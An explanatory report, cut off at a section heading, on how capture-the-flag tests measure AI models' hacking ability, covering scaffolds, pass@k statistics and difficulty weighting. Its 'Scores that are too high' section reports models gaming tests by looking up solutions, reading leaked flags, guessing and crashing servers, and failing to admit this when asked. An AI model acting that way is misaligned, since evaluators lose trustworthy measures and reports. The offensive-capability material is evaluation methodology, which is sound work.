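# From capture-the-flag scores to real cyberattack capability: how test results for AI models are combined and what they show

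## What is a capture-the-flag test, and what is it used to show?

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a computer-security puzzle. Its author hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, file or server. Solvers exploit the weakness to read the flag, then submit it for points. The DEF CON hacking conference hosted the first widely known CTF contest in 1996, and universities and employers now use the puzzles to teach and assess security skills. In some contests, teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's. Tests of AI models mostly use the other common format, a set of independent puzzles.

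The puzzles fall into a few categories. In web security challenges, the solver looks for a flaw in a website or the server behind it. Cryptography challenges involve weak or misused encryption, and reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. In exploitation challenges, the solver makes a faulty program do something its author never intended, often taking over the machine. In forensics challenges, the solver searches for the flag in evidence such as a disk image or a record of network traffic.

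AI developers and government institutes give language models these puzzles to find out how well the models can hack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the best models of two years earlier could barely manage beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. We can't infer from this score alone how often the model would succeed in attacks on real organisations. That inference takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

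### One challenge from start to finish

A puzzle called MOTP, from a 2022 Hong Kong contest, has all the usual parts of a capture-the-flag challenge. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 contest challenges, uses it as the worked example. In the task description, the solver gets a server's address, a list of eight starter files and the instruction to capture the flag on that server. The files contain the code of a login page that asks for one-time passwords, along with a dummy flag. The real flag is on the server, so the solver has to find a flaw in this copy of the code and then use it against the server. The code gives away a username and password, and a bug in its check on the one-time passwords lets a false one through.

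A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a model that issues commands and reads their results step by step, evaluators run it inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the standard Cybench scaffold, the model reads the task description and replies with a few lines of reflection and planning and one command, such as one to display a file. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine with security tools installed and returns the output. For its next reply, the model receives the original instructions and the last three exchanges. This repeats until the model submits an answer or has used 15 turns.

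The choice of scaffold changes the score. Zhang and colleagues also tried a scaffold with a fuller terminal, and counted the best of three attempts with each version. With the fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight challenges instead of seven, and GPT-4o solved four instead of seven. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). AISI's April 2026 tests allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the easier challenges and up to 50 million on the harder ones. A success rate therefore depends on the scaffold and token budget as well as the model, so two published rates for the same model can differ and both be correct.

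A program compares the submitted string with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Cybench also gives the point if the flag appears in the output of one of the agent's commands. The score does not depend on how the agent found the flag. In one run, Zhang and colleagues guided GPT-4o through the MOTP task with intermediate questions, and the model produced the flag even though it had failed to name the file that contained the password bug.

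### Why evaluators like the format

Evaluators can score an agent without reading its work, so they can run the same challenge many times, each time from a fresh copy of the environment. Repeated runs are necessary because an agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every challenge to make sure that failures were due to the agent and not to a broken challenge.

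Contests also provide a human comparison. Organisers record the first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. For the Cybench challenges, it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. A typical professional might need much longer, since these times come from the best contestants on the day. AISI instead grades its tasks by the cybersecurity experience they require, which is roughly one to three years for an apprentice-level task and ten or more for an expert-level task.

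Some CTF challenges resemble real hacking because they reproduce vulnerabilities from actual software. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) relies on this resemblance when it treats well-chosen CTFs as a proxy for the ability to attack. The lab acknowledges that a single challenge typically isolates a single skill, but thinks a well-structured series of them can imitate the complexity of a longer attack.

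### What a real intrusion involves

Security professionals describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's final goal. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides the chain into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about an organisation, its computers and its staff. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for instance by sending an employee a malicious message. In the breach stage, the attacker uses the weakness to gain access. In the last stage, "affect", the attacker explores the network, takes over more accounts and machines, and then steals, alters or disrupts something.

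The groundwork for a targeted attack can take months, according to the NCSC. Once inside, attackers are careful not to set off the monitoring and may disable it temporarily. The more capable attackers remove traces of the attack when they leave.

MOTP covers almost only the breach stage. The description names the target, so the agent does not have to choose one or find out what software it runs. The solver combines two weaknesses, but both are in the same small program. AISI describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps across many machines, which take human experts hours, days or weeks. Over that time, an attacker has to keep track of which passwords open which machines and which half-finished attempts are worth going back to.

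No one is monitoring the MOTP server either, so an agent can send it a hundred bad requests and lose only some of its budget. On a monitored network, one of those requests might raise an alarm, and the attacker would then have to work out what went wrong, whether anyone had noticed and what other way in was still open. At worst, an agent's mistakes in a CTF lose it the attempt, and the next one starts clean. CTF tasks are also guaranteed to have a solution, whereas someone attacking a real system has no such guarantee and must judge when to give up and try somewhere else.

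Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared existing tests with a seven-stage version of the chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They found that evaluators had paid much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities but little to reconnaissance, evading detection or keeping access to a compromised system, although models showed significant potential in these areas too.

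To test more of the attack chain at once, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out many linked steps. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test choosing an organisation to attack or breaking in.

### Attacking alone and helping a person

A model could contribute to an attack in two ways. It could carry out every stage itself, with a human doing little more than naming the goal, which is called an autonomous attack. Or it could help a person who stays in charge, by writing code, explaining an unfamiliar system or speeding up a tedious stage. Uplift is how much more people achieve with the model than without it.

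A model that cannot choose a target or recover from a failed step may still be valuable to an attacker who can do both. Shanghai AI Lab therefore uses CTFs to assess uplift, meaning how much a model helps a human attacker. It reasons that the puzzles match the separate technical skills an attack needs, and it wants tests of the full attack chain to assess autonomy. But the agent in a CTF works alone, so its score is evidence about tasks a person could hand over to it. The test does not measure how much better that person would then do.

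### Three inferences from a score to an attack

Any argument from CTF results to real attacks relies on three inferences, and each can fail while the other two hold.

An evaluator first infers how good an agent is at a kind of task from how often it obtains the flags. This inference is weaker when there are few puzzles. In AISI's July comparison, for example, any claim about expert skill depends on the 8 expert-level tasks out of 70. Obtaining a flag also doesn't always demonstrate the skill being tested. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes how an agent can score without the intended exploit, by reading an exposed flag, remembering a public solution, looking one up or guessing. Shanghai AI Lab gave its agents unrestricted internet access, so they could have looked up solutions.

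A model that can do every kind of step in an attack may still fail partway through a long sequence of them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports results for an OpenAI model on both separate challenges and full attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59% on scenarios that require a full attack workflow, including planning and recovery from failures. Some of that drop could come from the scoring, since a separate challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds once in several tries, while the scenario figure is an average. The scenarios may also contain harder steps. Even so, 59% is a high success rate for whole workflows, and it is much more direct evidence of whether the model can carry out a whole attack than the 20 out of 22.

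Government testers already draw the remaining inference, from a simulated attack to a real one, with qualifications. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They added that the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tools, doesn't penalize actions that would trigger alerts, and contains a deliberately built attack route.

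Evaluators have since removed some of those differences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. The gap between simulation and reality is now much smaller than it was in April, but a range is still a model of an organisation's network, and its builders decide what goes into it.

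### Who relies on the results

AI companies use cyber tests to help decide what a model needs before release. In September 2026, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra in a risk category that requires additional safeguards. OpenAI said the model got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The company also reported results that go well beyond puzzles, including two previously unknown vulnerabilities that the model found on its own.

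For government institutes, the timing of a test can matter as much as the result. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, by 27 July. AISI points out that after such a release, the developer cannot withdraw the model and users can remove its safeguards. AISI also uses these tests to estimate how many months open models trail closed ones, which it treats as time for defenders to prepare.

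Defenders are the largest group and the furthest from the data. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses all organisations, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the agency called on them to reassess their resilience now. It is harder to tell from a test what a particular organisation should change. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a high score on a reverse engineering CTF, which is not by itself a reason for a company to buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite its incident response plan. They would prefer evaluators to estimate how much a model reduces the cost of each stage of an attack, because cost and scarce expertise have so far limited the more complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

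## What does a success rate on a single challenge mean?

In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a set of trials by government AI institutes, one model made ten attempts at each of 79 challenges. On 45 of them, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Evaluators have to choose a figure to summarize such results, and their choice can make the same agent look very unlikely to succeed or almost certain to.

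### Three figures from one record

If an agent attempts one challenge ten times and obtains the flag three times, its average success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, is 30%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is relevant when an attacker can keep trying and needs to get in only once. The probability that all k attempts succeed measures reliability, which matters when an attacker gets one chance at each of many similar targets and must succeed every time.

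To estimate pass@k, evaluators run more than k attempts and ask how often a random selection of k from that record would contain a success. With n attempts, c successes, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the standard estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. In the invented case, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those selections contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The corresponding estimate of the chance of five successes in a row is C(c, k)/C(n, k), which is zero here because the record has only three successes. But if the agent's underlying success rate is 30%, the chance is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400.

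Calculating pass@5 directly from an estimated success rate gives results that are too low on average. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt fails five times in a row with probability 0.7 to the fifth power, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one success. That would be correct if the 30% were known exactly, but it is an estimate from ten attempts. Each further increase in the rate raises pass@5 by less, so an overestimate of the rate raises pass@5 by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The standard estimator is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but it can still be far off in any one of them. With two successes instead of three, it gives 78%, and with four it gives 98%.

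### How little ten attempts can establish

The 30% is itself very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%. (A method that produces such intervals captures the true rate at least 95% of the time.) The other two figures inherit this uncertainty, as the invented case shows:

| Underlying success rate | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
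|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | less than 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 65% | 99% | 12% |

If an agent fails a challenge ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. An agent with that rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty, and it would have a 95% chance of at least one success in its next ten. An evaluator would need about 300 consecutive failures to bring the bound below 1%. Failing every attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, unless the number of attempts is large or many similar challenges gave the same result.

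A benchmark's average is steadier than the success rate on any one challenge because luck partly cancels out across challenges. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts per challenge and then levelled off. But when the International Network split the results by setting, it found that ten attempts still left wide uncertainty intervals. It asks evaluators to always publish the number of attempts along with the intervals.

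Wei and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling each challenge's recorded attempts 5,000 times while keeping the set of challenges fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the score would vary if the same agent took the same test again. A claim about cryptography puzzles in general would need a wider interval, since another author's puzzles might be harder.

### Averaging over challenges

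Evaluators have to compute pass@k for each challenge first and then average the results. Suppose an agent always solves one challenge and never solves another. Its pass@10 is 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. Pooling the attempts would give a success rate of 50%, and treating each attempt as an independent 50% chance would then give a pass@10 of 99.9%. That figure is wrong because more attempts don't help with a challenge the agent can't solve. As k grows, the correct average approaches the share of challenges that the agent can solve at all.

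Published evaluations use very different values of k. According to Wei and colleagues, the original Cybench tests used 3, the UK and US institutes used 10 for OpenAI's o1, OpenAI used 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI computed its pass@12 from 16 attempts. By the standard estimator, a challenge solved once in those 16 attempts is averaged in with a score of 75%, although only 6% of the attempts succeeded.

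A near-perfect pass@k is hard to interpret without the average success rate. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on Cybench at pass@30 and that Claude Mythos Preview later reached 100% at pass@1. Although the two scores are almost identical, the second could reflect a large gain in reliability, because an agent with only a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt already has a pass@30 of 96%.

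Whether an attacker can use those extra attempts depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. Someone analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, so pass@k is the relevant figure. A login page that locks the account after several failures doesn't allow this, and for such targets Wei and colleagues set k to 1. Most capture-the-flag tests restart from a fresh copy each time, so their pass@k scores apply most directly to attacks that can be rehearsed or retried in private.

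### What moves the score

Wei and colleagues tested how much someone with little money could improve an agent. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and gave it no outside help beyond feedback on whether it had obtained the flag. Their main comparison used 36 test challenges from InterCode CTF, a benchmark built from a contest for high school students. With up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt, the unmodified agent had an average success rate of 58%. They then tried five kinds of change, including more attempts and longer ones, within a budget of eight hours on a high-end graphics processor. The best result was more than 40% above this baseline and cost under $36.

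Part of that gain comes from a change of measure. The 58% is a rate for single attempts, while the best results are for an attacker who can retry, and eight hours allowed up to 33 attempts at each challenge. The 40% gain is therefore not all an increase in skill. The extra successes are still real for an attacker who can retry, and plain repetition wasn't the most effective use of those hours, so a determined user could get more from a model than the usual pass@k shows. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and to show that it has.

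In the joint exercise, the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia instead varied the test settings for two unnamed open models, E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 InterCode challenges. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts per challenge and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time and fitted a statistical model to all the results. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of standard runs, Model E averaged 67.5% on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. Neither extra instructions to reason step by step nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect.

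An evaluator can easily mistake running out of tokens for a sign that the limit is too low. Model E ran out in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling its limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. The extra tokens didn't help because the model often repeated itself. Transcripts of 55% of its attempts show it at some point restating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Both models reached the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Stronger models can use far more, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on long simulated attacks.

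Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions on InterCode and its average score fell by 39%, while Model F hardly changed. (The exercise's closing list of findings swaps the two models on this point.) A setting that suits one model can therefore handicap another, and the Network recommends a quick trial on a few representative challenges before a full test.

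Removing a tool had little effect partly because the software behind it stayed on the machine. Agents that lost the tool for running Python scripts ran Python from the command line instead, which used far more tokens. Model E used 13 times its normal number of tokens on InterCode, and Model F used 120 times its normal number. Under a tight token budget, the same change might have made them fail many more challenges.

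In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges of the NYU CTF Bench, a collection from New York University's annual student contest. Moving the agents from an ordinary Linux system to one with more than 100 security tools installed raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, equivalent to 19 more challenges. Once the agents had good tools, automatically written prompts and tips for each category often made results worse. Together with the joint exercise, these results suggest that evaluators gain more from installing good tools than from rewording the instructions.

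Claude 4.5 Opus came first with 59%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. Wizwand's *Capture The Flag on NYU CTF Bench full 200-challenge* (2026), a leaderboard page for the same study, lists 118 and 104 solved challenges for these two models, 54 for the third-placed model and 5 for the last. If the 200 challenges are treated as a sample of all similar ones, each of the top two scores has a margin of error of about seven points, so their order is much less certain than their lead over the rest. Each solved challenge cost $2.12 with Claude and $0.43 with Gemini, a larger gap than the one between their scores, and an attacker with a fixed budget might care more about cost. Low scores don't necessarily mean inability, because, as Merves and colleagues point out, the scores also reflect how well each model works with the scaffold and its software connections.

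Comparisons between scaffolds are less settled. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports 19.0% on the NYU benchmark for D-CIPHER, a scaffold that divides the work among three agents, and 13.5% for an earlier scaffold called EnIGMA. It attributes the difference to the division of labour. But when *CTFusion* (2026) ran both scaffolds with the same three models on six categories of challenge, D-CIPHER did better in only two of the 18 comparisons. One explanation is that D-CIPHER's advantage depends on the model and configuration used. Whatever the cause, it is risky to attribute a difference between two scaffolds' scores to a single design choice.

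Players in live contests noticed a jump in AI performance around January and February 2026, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026). The paper links the jump more to larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) than to any one model release. Early models often couldn't fit an entire challenge in their context window. A score from a scaffold that cuts off the agent's history may therefore understate what the same model can do with more context.

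### Scores that are too high

Capture-the-flag challenges often come from public contests, and contestants often publish their solutions. If these end up in a model's training data, the model may recall a solution it could not have worked out. Evaluators call this contamination. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026) describes an extreme form, first reported for EnIGMA, in which a model writes an imaginary session in one response without ever interacting with the challenge. It makes up the observations and ends with a flag memorised in training.

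The evidence on how much contamination inflates scores is mixed. CTFusion tested agents on the older NYU challenges and in live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could harder challenges in the live competitions, and the two figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

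*AICrypto* (2025), by contrast, found that models tended to do worse on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without them. It concludes that contamination has not meaningfully inflated performance, but the comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to difficult challenges, which would hide any benefit from having seen the solutions, and a challenge without an official solution may still have unofficial ones. The result does make it unlikely that recall accounts for most of the successes on that benchmark.

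An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test, even if the challenge is newer than its training data. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve Cybench challenges three times, and o3 had done so once. Agents had also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Every model tried to guess flags, but no guess succeeded. Writing for CAISI in November 2025, Hamin and Edelman put successful cheating at 0.3% or more of all Cybench runs. The figure was 4.8% on an internal test of known vulnerabilities, where some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

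More recent studies describe cheating as common. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in cyber tests had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit to it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges and concluded that cheating raises reported scores far above genuine ability. These results are compatible with CAISI's 0.3%, because that figure counts only successful cheating, includes failed runs in the total and comes mostly from older models.

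*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* gives the most detailed accounting, reconstructing 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges to check whether the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. It had done so for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking.

The details don't support treating the remainder as cheating. People checked the source of 127 flags that appeared only in a model's reasoning. The model had worked out 115 of them, which can be a legitimate way to solve a cryptography puzzle. Nine were recalled from training, one had leaked and one was a lucky guess. Many other flags came from the target without any visible exploit, in some cases because the challenge left them exposed. Capturing such a flag is weak evidence of hacking skill, but the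 flaw is in the challenge's design. The stricter score is a better basis for claims about exploitation, but the ordinary score is still a fair count of puzzles solved.

Evaluators can use live contests or private challenges to limit contamination, and block internet access to prevent lookups. Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating in the prompt what is forbidden, closing loopholes in the scoring, and reviewing transcripts with the help of AI tools. A quick automatic check of the transcripts isn't enough. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tested a check that looked only at the command that first revealed the flag. It flagged 28% of the supported solves and 29% of the unsupported ones, which is no better than chance. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or a shortcut, depending on what came before it.

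### Scores that are too low

A model that refuses to attempt a challenge gets the same zero as a model that tries and fails. To measure maximum capability, AISI has disabled the providers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking requests. A score from such a test applies to an attacker who gets around the filters, but it overstates what the model will do for ordinary customers.

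Some models also give up too soon. In the joint exercise, Model F abandoned the task in about 40% of its failed attempts under the standard prompt. Wei and colleagues had removed the give-up option from their scaffold to keep the agent working. This is a small example of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and it can improve a weak result without changing the model.

Some challenges are broken, which can lower the success rate. Wei and colleagues discarded ten of InterCode's 100 challenges. Seven needed servers that were no longer running, two had flags hidden in images that a text-only agent couldn't see, and one lacked a necessary file. *CyberEvolver* (2026) excluded eight of the 200 NYU challenges because they wouldn't start reliably. Merves and colleagues report results for all 200. If the same eight were broken in their test, excluding them would raise the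 top score only from 59% to about 61%.

Faults that affect only some attempts are harder to spot. In one InterCode challenge, the instructions refer to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file is actually named "encrypt.py". According to the International Network, this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of those challenges could still be solved another way, so these percentages don't measure how many successes the faults prevented. The Network suggests checking that success was possible on every challenge and considering whether to exclude challenges where faults repeatedly caused failure.

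The best time to find such faults is before the test. For Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an experienced security tester solved every challenge before the models attempted it. That confirms that a solution exists, but the agent's machine may still lack something the tester had. In the joint exercise, an automated review found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 InterCode challenges that the models usually failed, and in very few of the ones they usually solved. Some of the challenges they usually failed may have been hard mainly because the agents couldn't download what they needed.

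## How should results from easy and hard challenges be combined?

The mix of easy and hard challenges in a test can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy challenges and 10% of hard ones, while model B solves 75% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. On a test with 80 easy and 20 hard challenges, A leads by 78% to 72%. On a test with equal numbers of each, B leads by 67.5% to 52.5%.

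B can often do what few people can, so it would probably be more concerning to someone worried about sophisticated attacks. Someone worried about a flood of simple attacks might be more concerned about A. A combined score has to give more weight to one of these concerns, even if the evaluator didn't mean to choose between them.

### Averages and weights

A plain average counts every challenge equally. It is the right figure if the mix of challenges in the test resembles the mix of problems the reader cares about, but benchmark designers mostly have to work with the puzzles that contests have published. In the invented example, the two models tie when hard challenges make up two sevenths of the test, or about 29%. A leads if the share is smaller, and B leads if it is larger.

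The same thing happens with real data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an AISI paper on the statistics of AI tests, reports how Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model got about 47% of the coding problems and 84% of the reasoning questions right. Pooling all the answers gives an average of about 78%, because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. Averaging the two scores gives about 65.5%. A company that had promised extra safeguards for any model above 70% (an invented threshold) would have to add them if it pooled the answers, but not if it averaged the two scores.

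An evaluator can instead give hard challenges more weight. On the invented test with 80 easy and 20 hard challenges, B takes the lead once a hard challenge counts more than 1.6 times as much as an easy one. But the weights are hard to justify. Contest organisers award more points for harder puzzles, but they set the points before anyone has attempted the puzzles. Weights based on first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, would at least reflect how people performed.

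### Cybench and first solve time

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's 40 challenges from four contests and aimed for a wide range of difficulty. The challenges were all released between 2022 and 2024. Their first solve times run from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, a 747-fold range, and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the time is an equal step.

First solve time predicted the 2024 results well. Eight models each attempted every challenge once, and no model working unaided solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Of the challenges with first solve times of 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model. The hardest challenge, a cryptography puzzle called Robust CBC, requires several separate insights, and no model solved it even with guidance on which method to use.

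The average does not show this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 17.5%, or 7 flags out of 40. A model that captured seven flags from across the difficulty range would get the same score, but it would be much more worrying than one that solved no challenge above 11 minutes.

An evaluator could weight each challenge by its first solve time, for example in proportion to the logarithm of that time. In 2024, no model would have gained from the heaviest weights, since none had solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes unaided. The choice of weights matters more for a model that solves half of the hard challenges.

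Weighting each challenge by the logarithm of its time keeps a few very long challenges from dominating the score. If the weights were proportional to time, the hardest challenge would count as much as 747 of the easiest. With the logarithm, it counts about 10.5 times as much as the easiest if time is measured in minutes, but only 2.4 times as much if it is measured in seconds. In some cases, the choice of unit could change which model comes first. A ranking shouldn't depend on that choice, so an evaluator who uses logarithmic weights has to show that other reasonable weights lead to the same conclusion.

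First solve times are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Different contests attract different teams, so a time of 50 minutes may reflect a different level of difficulty in each. When GPT-4o, with the help of guiding questions, solved a challenge with a first solve time of 52 minutes, Zhang and colleagues warned that the challenge was hard to compare directly with others because it came from a different contest. An easy challenge may also have a long first solve time because teams were busy with other challenges.

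Models have since passed the 11-minute limit. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with the turning point in the second half of 2025. The figures are not perfectly comparable, since some come from subsets of the challenges and some older ones include a correction for contamination, but Claude Mythos Preview's later score of 100% confirms the upward trend. When a model solves every challenge, the choice of weights makes no difference, because every weighted average is 100%. Cybench can still show that a weaker model is behind, but it can't distinguish between the best ones.

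### Separate scores for each tier

Reporting a separate score for each difficulty tier avoids having to choose weights. If model A solves 95% of easy challenges and 10% of hard ones, while model B solves 75% and 60%, readers can decide which tier matters more. AISI reports its results this way. As of spring 2026, its suite had 95 narrow tasks, which are self-contained and test skills such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. The four tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

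Test conditions differ between tiers. In its April 2026 results, AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens per attempt in the two harder tiers as in the two easier ones, and it has found that raising such limits changes how difficult a task agents can solve. A drop between the apprentice and practitioner scores therefore probably understates how much harder the practitioner tasks are. Comparing models within a tier is safer than comparing scores across tiers.

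Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-tier results for four models: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It gives no error bars, but their rough size can be estimated from these figures. The percentages match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105, which would fit 21 challenges with five attempts at each. AISI made five attempts per challenge in this tier in April.

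If so, chance variation between attempts alone gives each score a 95% margin of error of at most about 9 or 10 points. The margin is wider for a claim about expert-level tasks in general, because AISI could have picked 21 other challenges. It widens further the more consistently a model solves or fails each challenge. If a model always solves some challenges and never solves the rest, five attempts provide no more information than one, and the margin grows to about 20 points.

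GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is only three successes out of 105, which is little reason to think it is better at hacking. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in these results and 73% in AISI's April report, a larger difference than the one between the two models. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are also too close to rank. The gap between the two pairs is larger. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points for this set of challenges. For expert-level tasks in general, the margin could be as large as 29 points if each model had faced its own random selection. But they presumably faced the same challenges, and comparing them challenge by challenge would probably narrow the margin. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore clear on AISI's tasks, and likely but less certain on similar ones.

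Separate scores for each difficulty tier can also reveal a change that an average would blur. Each task in Irregular's private Atomic Tasks suite tests a basic skill, such as analysing an encryption scheme. Models improved steadily on the easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On the hard tasks, which involve finding several weaknesses and chaining them together, success rates stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Each point on Irregular's curves averages the best models of the time, and the scaffolds also changed, so the jump shows what the best available systems could do. Irregular credits a mix of better reasoning, training data and tools.

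### Do the labels match the difficulty?

A tier score is only useful if the challenges in a harder tier are harder for models, and difficulty labels are often wrong for individual challenges. Across the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the average score, with partial credit, was 3% on one challenge with the difficulty label 0 and 69% on another. The average on a challenge with the label 3 was 8%, slightly higher than on the first of these. On FrontierCyber, a newer benchmark, models solved challenges in the "hard" tier more often than those in the "medium" tier.

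Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used *SecProbe*, a defensive benchmark, to test whether they could set difficulty in advance. In SecProbe, AI agents write software and plant weaknesses in it, and the model under test has to find and repair them. The team created 30 sets of three tasks, labelled easy, medium and hard. The tasks in a set involved the same type of weakness and the same kind of software, but differed in features such as the size of the code and the number of weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol made five attempts at each task and passed 44% of the time on the easy tasks, 27% on the medium ones and 13% on the hard ones. The labels therefore worked well on average, but only 22 of the 30 sets came out in the intended order. With so few attempts per task, luck could explain some of the exceptions.

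AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sorts tasks by how long a human expert would need, and six of them take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without that limit. Its score on expert-level tasks was 71.4%. If both results come from the same pool of tasks, some of the tasks that GPT-5.5 fails take people less time than the ones it always solves. Ranking tasks by the experience they require then gives a different order from ranking them by time, and neither order quite matches how hard the tasks are for the model.

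### Partial credit

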